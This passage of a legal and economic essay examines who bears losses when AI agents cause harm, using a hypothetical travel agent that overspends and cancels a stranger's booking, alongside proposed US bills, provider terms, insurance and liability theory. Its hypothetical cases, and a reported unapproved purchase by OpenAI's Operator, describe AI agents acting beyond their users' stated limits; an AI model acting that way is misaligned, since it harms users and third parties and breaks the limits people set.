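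A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would fill the gap for hacking. The AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to cover operators and developers of AI agents. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the main terms. Operators would face criminal and civil liability if they knew their AI agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Developers would face the same liability if they knew or should have known their AI agent could hack and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent it. The federal and state attorneys general could bring cases, and Murphy has said executives might go to prison.

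Most leading developers test their models' hacking skills, so they would struggle to deny knowing about them. A case against a developer would therefore depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. That is essentially a negligence standard, which is normal in a civil claim but unusually low for a serious crime. Hawley had earlier said the planned bill was about reckless design, which would require prosecutors to prove that a developer consciously ignored a risk. The choice of standard could determine whether the person responsible for a badly isolated test faces a damages claim or a prison sentence.

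It is slightly unclear whether the bill had been introduced. Hawley's release of October 1, 2026, carried by Targeted News Service, says the senators "announced" it, while Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, describes it as introduced. Either way, it was not law, and it would face the same deadline as the AI LEAD Act and the AI AGENT Act.

### Britain and Singapore

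British lawyers have mostly studied how existing law divides responsibility. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement relies mainly on contracts and negligence. It is an expert opinion, so courts do not have to follow it. The Law Commission's discussion paper identifies possible liability gaps but does not recommend a reform.

Britain has gone further for self-driving cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the injured person and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which followed recommendations from the Law Commission and its Scottish counterpart, protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself and requires a company to take responsibility for the system. The same arrangement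 could suit AI agents, since the victim would not need to work out which of several companies made the mistake. But it relies on insurance that the law already requires for cars. The 2018 act also covers only injuries and property damage, so copying it exactly would not help someone who lost only money.

Singapore's IMDA has considered how private law might divide responsibility among developers, providers of tools and platforms, deployers and users. Lee and colleagues note that IMDA's paper does not prescribe a single division. That caution is understandable, because the right division for an AI agent that a bank configures for its own staff may be wrong for one that a consumer downloads and never adjusts. However, it leaves courts to decide most of how responsibility should be divided.

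### What the band could recover

If the band sues the provider for negligence, it can probably prove carelessness, because the risk was obvious and a confirmation step would have been easy to add. It will have more trouble persuading the court that the provider owed a duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss. Whether such a duty exists may depend on the state. In *People Express Airlines v. Consolidated Rail* (1985), a chemical fire at a rail yard forced an airline to evacuate its terminal at Newark airport. New Jersey's highest court let the airline sue for its lost business, because it belonged to an identifiable group that the defendants had reason to know would suffer. But in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's highest court refused to let local businesses recover in negligence for income they lost when a long gas leak drove residents away.

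The band's position is closer to the airline's than to that of the businesses near the leak, because the band is one identifiable customer and its booking was in the account the provider's AI agent was using. That gives it a respectable argument in New Jersey and a weaker one in California. A negligence claim against Mara would be difficult anywhere, unless she knew the AI agent had done something similar before.

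Constructing intent could help the band more, because it might then sue for deliberate interference with its contract, as it could sue the spiteful musician. If the logs showed that the AI agent recognized the booking as the band's and cancelled it to free up money or a seat for Mara, its conduct would look intentional. If they showed that it mistook the booking for an old one of Mara's, even a person who did the same would have made an honest mistake. The band would also need the court to attribute the intent to the provider, which designed the system and can afford to pay. Attributing it to Mara would make her liable for $20,000 because of a plan she never had.

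Current strict liability law would not compensate the band, since the rules on dangerous activities and animals cover physical harm. The Future of Life Institute's bill would not help either. Its threshold is $1 billion, which 50,000 bands losing $20,000 each would reach only if a court counted cancelled bookings as property damage. A law like the CLAIM Act would be the band's best chance of recovering the full amount from a developer without proving carelessness, if Congress wrote it to cover financial loss. Until then, the band may well have to bear the loss itself.

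Mara faces similar limits with the $4,800 fare. The provider was probably careless to let its AI agent ignore a stated price, but her loss is also purely economic, and a court would normally look to her contract with the provider to decide who bears it. Constructing intent would add little, because overspending is not obviously an intentional wrong even when a person does it. She would bear the cost unless the contract or a new strict liability law shifted it.

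People at the provider arranged to receive the $90 commission and chose not to tell Mara about it, so the intent gap does not affect this money. If Mara can show that the provider owed her loyalty, she can claim the $90, and the provider cannot blame the AI agent for a deal that the company made.

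## Which rules give developers reason to build in oversight?

Under current law the band will probably bear its $20,000 loss, and Mara may well bear most of hers. Who bears a loss affects how companies design AI agents, because a provider that never pays for a wrongful cancellation saves no money by preventing one. Economists therefore judge a liability rule largely by what it leads people to do before anything goes wrong.

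### The cheapest precaution

Mara could have saved the band's trip by keeping her AI agent out of the shared account, the travel company by checking with the band before accepting the cancellation, and the provider by making the agent ask before canceling. In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing a loss on the party who could have avoided it at the lowest cost, known as the cheapest cost avoider. Here that is probably the provider, because it can add one check to the agent that protects everyone its users might harm.

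Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, points out in *Liability for Accidents* (2005) that this idea assumes one party's precaution is enough alone. It often isn't with AI agents, because each party can remove only some of the risk. A model developer can make the model better at following instructions, a provider can add a spending limit, and a user can write a clearer request. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that when several parties can each reduce the harm, a rule that shields one of them from liability encourages that party to invest too little in prevention.

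### Care and activity

A driver can cause fewer accidents by driving more carefully or by driving less. Economists refer to how carefully he drives as his level of care, and to how much he drives as his level of activity.

Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and h the harm an accident does. Shavell looks for the x that minimizes x + p(x)h, the combined cost of precautions and accidents. That level of spending rarely produces the safest possible product. *How to Count AIs* (2026) similarly argues that having people monitor an AI agent's every decision would cost far more than using the agent is worth.

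In theory, strict liability and negligence both lead a company to take this level of care. Under strict liability, the company pays for both precautions and accidents, so it tries to minimize the total. Under negligence, a company that takes the care courts require pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, which is cheaper than being careless and paying for all of them.

The two rules lead to different amounts of activity. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), Shavell imagines taxi drivers who all drive carefully but still sometimes hit pedestrians. Under negligence, they owe nothing for those accidents, so fares leave out the cost. People then take more taxis than they would at the full price, and more pedestrians get hurt. Under strict liability, fares rise to cover the expected cost of accidents. The same would be true of the price of an AI agent, with people like the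 band in the pedestrians' position.

This argument also counts against the rule that strict liability applies only to uncommon activities. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2018) accepts that strict liability should apply only to dangerous activities, but sees no good reason to exempt those that are common. On that view, developers of AI agents should not be exempt from strict liability just because the agents are widely used.

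Strict liability also encourages precautions that a court cannot see. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. For a provider, it might be how seriously its engineers take odd entries in the logs. A judge in a negligence case would struggle to set a standard for that, but a company that pays for every accident has a reason to investigate those entries.

A user who knows she will get all her money back has less reason to be careful. The usual solution is a defense of contributory negligence, which reduces or defeats a careless person's claim. This defense makes sense in Mara's case, because she could have used a card with a $600 limit. It matters less for the band, which had little chance to prevent the harm.

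### A confirmation step for 50 cents

The figures in this example are invented. A provider's AI agent has a 1 in 5,000 chance per user per year of causing a $20,000 loss to a stranger, so the expected harm is $4.00 per user. A confirmation step before cancellations would cut the chance to 1 in 50,000 and the expected harm to $0.40. It would cost $0.50 per user per year, including the annoyance to users. The step is worth having because it lowers the total cost from $4.00 to $0.90.

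| Rule | Provider's yearly cost per user without the step | With the step | Does it add the step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, and every victim recovers | $4.00 | $0.90 | Yes |
| Strict liability, but only 10% of victims recover | $0.40 | $0.54 | No |
| Negligence, and every victim of carelessness recovers | $4.00 | $0.50 | Yes |
| Only the user is liable | $0 | $0.50 | Only if users will pay for it |

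Under strict liability, the step saves the provider $3.60 multiplied by the share of claims that succeed, so it pays for itself if that share is above about 14% ($0.50 divided by $3.60). Claims that victims never bring count as failures, so the real share could easily be below 14%.

Negligence does slightly better on this measure. If courts treat omitting the step as careless, adding it removes all of the provider's liability, and it is worthwhile once 12.5% of victims would recover. But victims bear the remaining $0.40, and the court has to recognize that the step was a reasonable precaution. Companies may also take too many precautions if they can't predict what a court will require. Shavell shows that a defendant who fears being wrongly found careless can have reason to take more care than the law demands. A provider might, for example, ask users to approve so many trivial actions that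 they stop reading the prompts.

Putting liability on the user alone works if she understands the risk and can compare products. She should then be willing to pay 50 cents to avoid $3.60 of expected liability. Shavell uses restaurants to show why this can fail. If diners know how common food poisoning is in general but can't see which kitchens are clean, a restaurant that spends money on hygiene can't charge more for its meals. Users can see a confirmation screen, so competition may lead providers to add one, but users can't see how well a provider tests its software. If the law leaves the loss with the band, neither the provider nor the user has a financial reason to want the step.

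### Companies that cannot pay

The example assumes that the provider can pay for the harm. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, considers defendants who can't. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 as though it were $30,000, because that is the most he can lose. He takes too little care, and may take up an activity that he would avoid if he had to pay for all the harm.

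A start-up with $2 million could compensate one band. But if a faulty update made its AI agent cancel 1,000 bookings at $20,000 each, the company would owe $20 million and have had reason to guard against losing only the $2 million it had. Shavell finds this problem less severe under negligence, because taking the required care removes the liability rather than just making it less likely.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish defendants who cannot pay from those who are rarely held liable. The 14% threshold concerns the second group. If only one victim in ten sues, a court could in principle restore the incentive to take care by awarding ten times the loss, but higher awards do not have this effect on defendants who cannot pay them.

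### When oversight makes a company liable

Under some legal tests, the more control a company has, the more likely it is to be liable. These tests can discourage companies from building in oversight, even though liability is supposed to promote it.

Suppose the 50 cents buys a check that the provider runs itself, with the same effect on risk as the confirmation step. Without the check, the provider looks like a distant toolmaker, and there is a 10% chance that a court holds it responsible for a given loss. Its expected liability is 10% of the $4.00 expected loss, or $0.40. With the check, the provider is supervising the work, and the chance rises to 90%. It then pays $0.50 for the check and expects to pay 90% of the remaining $0.40 expected loss, for a total of $0.86. Leaving out the check therefore saves the provider $0.46, but it adds $3.56 to the losses other people can expect to bear.

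If the chance were 90% either way, the provider's cost would fall from $3.60 to $0.86, and it would add the check.

The paradox arises only if the check greatly increases the provider's chance of being held liable. With these figures, the provider runs the check if its chance of liability without the check is above about 22%. A precaution that prevents nine accidents in ten is also unusually effective, and a smaller jump in liability would discourage a weaker one.

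Treating an AI agent as an employee most clearly risks discouraging oversight, because the test for employment depends on control. A company that has the right to control the agent cannot avoid liability just by choosing not to supervise it, but judges often infer that right from what the company does in practice. Lior's proposal to identify the principal by asking who supervised the system has the same weakness. *Amazon v. Perplexity* gives providers a reason to keep their servers from contacting websites directly, even where direct contact would make an AI agent easier to stop.

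Rules that depend on what a provider knows can also discourage monitoring. If a provider is strictly liable only after it learns that its AI agent tends to cancel other people's bookings, it may prefer not to monitor the agent. Adding "or should have known" to the rule removes much of that temptation.

Approval steps can weaken a developer's reason to build in oversight, since they may shift responsibility to the user. According to Chang, a person who approves a choice has made the decision herself. A provider might therefore prefer an approval button to a more effective internal check, even if users press the button without reading. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a similar problem inside businesses, where the employee who approves the last step risks being held responsible while the designer of the faulty memory or retrieval system does not.

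A legislature could avoid the paradox by assigning responsibility by role, for example to the business that supplies the AI agent and can change it. The company's oversight would then affect how much harm it caused, but not whether it was the right defendant. A duty to supervise would also help, because failing to monitor would itself be a breach. Kolt suggests basing the liability of those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents on the agency rule that covers selection, training and oversight. Courts can also hold missing records against a company, as the EU's disclosure rules allow.

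Rule 407 of the U.S. Federal Rules of Evidence already deals with part of the problem. It bars a claimant from using a safety measure that the defendant added after an accident to prove that the defendant was careless or the product defective. Without that rule, a provider might hesitate to add a confirmation step after the band complained. However, the rule allows such evidence to prove control if the defendant disputes it, and control is the point at issue when a court is deciding who the employer is.

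### How the categories compare

| Category | Who pays | Oversight it rewards | What it neglects or distorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract law, with the AI agent as the user's tool | The user | Spending limits and approval steps that users can see | Losses to strangers, and flaws that users cannot see |
| Provider as the user's legal agent | The provider, to its customer | Firm limits, disclosure, and logs of instructions | Strangers; it also rewards token approval steps that make the user the decision-maker |
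| AI agent as an employee | The business that controls the work | Monitoring, and careful choice of suppliers | Businesses may give up control to avoid being the employer |
| Product liability | The provider, and sometimes the model developer | Safe defaults, testing, updates and recalls; in the EU, good records too | Pure economic loss and most business data |
| Trust and other fiduciary law | A provider that has undertaken to put the user first | Disclosure of commissions, and records of dealings | Strangers; a provider may avoid the duty by never accepting it |
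| Negligence | Whoever was careless, otherwise the victim | Known, cheap precautions that a court can check | Hidden precautions, the scale of use, and much pure economic loss |
| Strict liability under a new statute | Whichever company the statute names | Any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, including withdrawing a feature | Companies that cannot pay, users' own care, and perhaps useful products |

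A provider can switch off an AI agent's faulty cancellation feature for everyone within minutes, while a carmaker issuing a recall has to persuade thousands of owners to visit a garage. Strict liability gives the provider a reason to switch the feature off as soon as the expected harm exceeds the lost revenue. A rule that treats the agent as the user's tool, and makes only users pay for the harm, gives the provider much less reason to do so.

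### What providers' contracts say

Providers have mostly used their contracts to shift losses away from themselves. OpenAI added a section on agent features to its terms on September 30, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026). The November 13 version of OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) makes users responsible for agents' actions and transactions. It also requires users to provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing actions. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) similarly make the user responsible for "all Actions" and warn that these may not work as the user intended.

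The terms also limit what a user can recover. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cap the company's total liability at $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Anthropic's cap is $100 or six months' fees. If Mara paid $20 a month for an AI agent on OpenAI's terms, she could recover at most $240 of her $4,800, assuming a court enforced the cap.

Such a cap could remove the incentive in the confirmation example if the victim were a customer. Even if every claim succeeded, $240 would cover 1.2% of a $20,000 loss, far below the 14% at which the confirmation step pays for itself. OpenAI also requires individual arbitration for most disputes and bars class actions, though users can opt out of arbitration within 30 days and can still use small claims courts.

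The band never accepted these terms, so the cap would not bind it. But Anthropic's terms require the user to indemnify the company, meaning cover its losses, for claims that arise from her use of the service. If the band won $20,000 from a provider with the same clause, the provider could ask Mara for the money. A court might well refuse to enforce the clause against a consumer. If it did enforce the clause, Mara would bear the loss that strict liability was meant to place on the provider, even though she cannot change the software. OpenAI requires such an indemnity only from businesses.

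The Loyal Agents project surveyed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that all four shifted risk to users and none accepted duties of loyalty or care. OpenAI's and xAI's business terms also state that the company is not the customer's agent.

Business customers do little better. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) warns that suppliers' disclaimers can cover an AI agent that approves a wrong payment or misprices a product, even if the customer configured it correctly. Suppliers' indemnities are usually narrow. OpenAI's covers claims that output infringes intellectual property, and a customer loses it by disabling or ignoring the relevant safety features. That condition gives customers a sensible incentive to use the safeguards, but the indemnity does not cover a cancelled booking. The Future of Life Institute complains that developers push liability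 onto smaller firms that have little ability to test or fix the model.

Contracts cannot waive some rules, such as UETA's right to undo certain purchases made in error. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, providers have responded with confirmation prompts, alerts and purchase limits. The right probably does not cover an AI agent's own mistakes, but a company that is unsure whether it does may add a confirmation prompt anyway.

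American Express, by contrast, has offered to take on some losses. Kubinec (2026), in *American Express releases tools to build AI payments*, reports that the company promised in April to protect cardholders from erroneous purchases by AI agents registered with it. An executive said that agents will improve and that confident customers will bring more transactions. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* describes the protection as a future service for US credit cards. A claim qualifies only if the company received the cardholder's authenticated instructions and she first tried to return the purchase. The company may reject claims based on vague instructions such as "best" or "really nice".

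Mara's $600 limit is easy to verify, so she could probably recover the full $4,800 under such a scheme. The band would get nothing, because the promise is only to cardholders. The scheme also gives providers of AI agents a reason to record clear limits, since their users get no protection otherwise. Whether it makes providers more careful about obeying those limits depends on whether American Express charges them for mistakes or removes the worst providers from its register.

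### Insurers as supervisors

People with liability insurance may take less care because they don't pay for the harm themselves. But Shavell found that an insurer can restore the incentive to take care if it can observe precautions and charge less to customers who take them. Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) reaches the same conclusion about compulsory insurance, which also helps when defendants have too little money to pay damages. Minimum asset requirements might keep out small companies whose products are worth having.

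An insurer can easily check whether an AI agent has a spending limit, an approval step and a log, but would have much more trouble judging how well a developer trained the model. Insurance might therefore encourage these visible safeguards more than the research that would make them less necessary.

Many insurers may prefer to avoid the risk. Carrier Management (2026) describes three standard exclusions for generative AI that insurers can add to general business policies. They apply to bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Mara's and the band's losses fall into none of these categories. Professional liability policies are more relevant because they cover financial losses from bad work, but the insurer Berkley has introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for them that reportedly extends to the use or development of AI in general.

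In July 2026 nobody knew how many insurers would use the exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted by Carrier Management, expects insurers to adopt them quickly but thinks some will instead charge an extra premium to cover the risk. Older policies that do not mention AI may cover it by default.

New products have also appeared. Armilla's *AI Insurance* advertises liability cover for AI companies and a policy that pays their customers when an AI agent misses a contractual target. According to GARP, an association of risk professionals, Lloyd's of London partnered with Armilla on a warranty product. An insurer that pays when an AI agent fails has a strong reason to test the agent first, though the insurer will know much less about mistakes such as the band's than about car crashes.

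The law firm Honigman warns businesses that if their own insurance policies exclude AI, the supplier's indemnity may be their only protection. Those indemnities rarely cover an AI agent's mistakes, so a business could easily end up with no protection. That would give it a strong reason to supervise its AI agents, but it might lack the access to do so effectively.

### Evidence from roads, hospitals and aircraft

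Studies of other industries show that liability changes behavior, though not always for the better. Some of the best-known concern no-fault car insurance, under which injured people claim from their own insurer and have less right to sue the other driver. *Insurance, Liability, and Accidents* (Elisabeth Landes, 1982) compared American states and estimated that no-fault laws raised fatal accidents by 2% to 15%, depending on how far they restricted lawsuits. *The Incentive Effects of No-Fault Automobile Insurance* (Cummins, Phillips and Weiss, 2001) also found higher death rates, using data from 1982 to 1994 and allowing for the possibility that accident rates had influenced which states adopted no-fault. But a 2001 RAND study by David Loughran found no significant effect on fatal accidents.

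Military hospitals provided a cleaner comparison because active-duty American service members could not sue for careless treatment there, while their relatives could. In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), Frakes and Gruber used this difference, along with base hospital closures that forced patients to go elsewhere. They estimated that immunity from lawsuits cut inpatient spending by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. The threat of lawsuits had apparently led to extra tests and treatment without visibly improving health. Liability could similarly lead developers of AI agents to add unnecessary approval prompts.

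Liability can also make potential victims less careful. A 1994 law ended most product liability claims against makers of small aircraft once a plane was 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok, in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), compared planes on either side of that age and found that accidents became less likely once the law barred most claims. Owners and pilots seem to have taken more care as a result. This is a good argument for letting a user's carelessness reduce her claim, but a pilot has far more control over a plane than Mara had over her AI agent.

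There appears to be no comparable study of AI agents. Researchers would need a reliable count of wrong purchases and cancellations, and nobody keeps one. They would also need similar products under different liability rules, but providers tend to sell the same AI agent everywhere. Researchers might eventually be able to compare products released under the EU's old and new product liability rules, but AI agents are improving so quickly that it would be hard to tell whether the law or better models caused any difference. For now, the case that liability would make AI agents safer rests on theory and on evidence from industries where the harm is mostly physical.

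### Could liability keep useful products away?

People often cite small aircraft as an example of liability driving out a useful product. American manufacturers shipped about 17,800 in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Cessna stopped making its single-engine piston planes in 1986, blaming lawsuits, and started again after a 1994 law limited suits over older planes. Fuel prices and a large supply of used planes also hurt sales.

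Medical implants are a closer parallel to AI agents because of their supply chain. Around 1990, lawsuits over failed jaw implants spread to the chemical companies that had supplied the material, and some large suppliers stopped selling to implant makers. Galasso and Luo's *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices and found that implant patents fell by roughly a third. A model developer that earned a few cents from each booking might likewise refuse to supply its model for AI travel agents if it could owe $20,000 for one mistake.

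Companies also receive only part of the benefit their products create. If an AI agent saves a user ten hours a year and she pays $20 for it, a provider that must pay for all the harm but earns only the $20 may withdraw a service that does more good than harm. Raising the price would solve this only if users would pay it. In the invented example, however, full strict liability costs the provider $0.90 per user per year once it adds the confirmation step, which seems too little to drive a good product off the market. Withdrawal is more likely when damages are huge or hard to predict. Viscusi and Moore found a similar pattern in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), where moderate liability costs were associated with more research spending by manufacturers and very high costs with less.

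### Regulation beside liability

A regulator can require a confirmation step before anyone gets hurt. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares regulation with liability by who knows more about the risk, whether companies can pay for the harm, whether they might avoid being sued, and how much each system costs to run.

A provider knows its own product better than an official does and can change it weekly, which favors liability over regulation for most AI agents. A regulation that required approval for every purchase could soon be out of date, or could ruin an agent that buys office supplies reliably. Regulation works better when one failure could bankrupt the company, because the company could not pay for the harm. It also works better when the company is likely to escape a lawsuit, as with hidden $90 commissions that few users will ever discover. Neither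 approach is clearly cheaper to run. Regulators must inspect companies that never harm anyone, while courts deal only with actual disputes but can easily spend more than Mara's $4,200 on resolving one.

Regulations could sensibly require the simple things that nearly every AI agent needs, such as commission disclosure, usable logs and a working stop button, and leave finer design choices to liability. Meeting the regulations should not end a company's liability. ARI notes that OpenAI's Operator agent made an unapproved purchase even though OpenAI had already built safeguards against this. OpenAI would have complied with a rule that required safeguards, whereas liability for the purchase would have given it a reason to make sure they worked.

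ARI also discusses offering companies immunity from lawsuits in return for outside audits and disclosure. This could overcome the control paradox, because a company would no longer increase its legal risk by looking for problems. But the band would still bear its loss unless the immunity came with a no-fault fund. The United States has combined broad immunity with such a fund for vaccines since the 1980s, when lawsuits had led several manufacturers to stop making them. A tax of 75 cents for each disease a dose prevents pays for the fund, which compensates injured people without proof of fault. The tax does not depend on a manufacturer's safety record, so the system relies on drug regulators to keep vaccines safe, and AI agents have no equivalent regulator.
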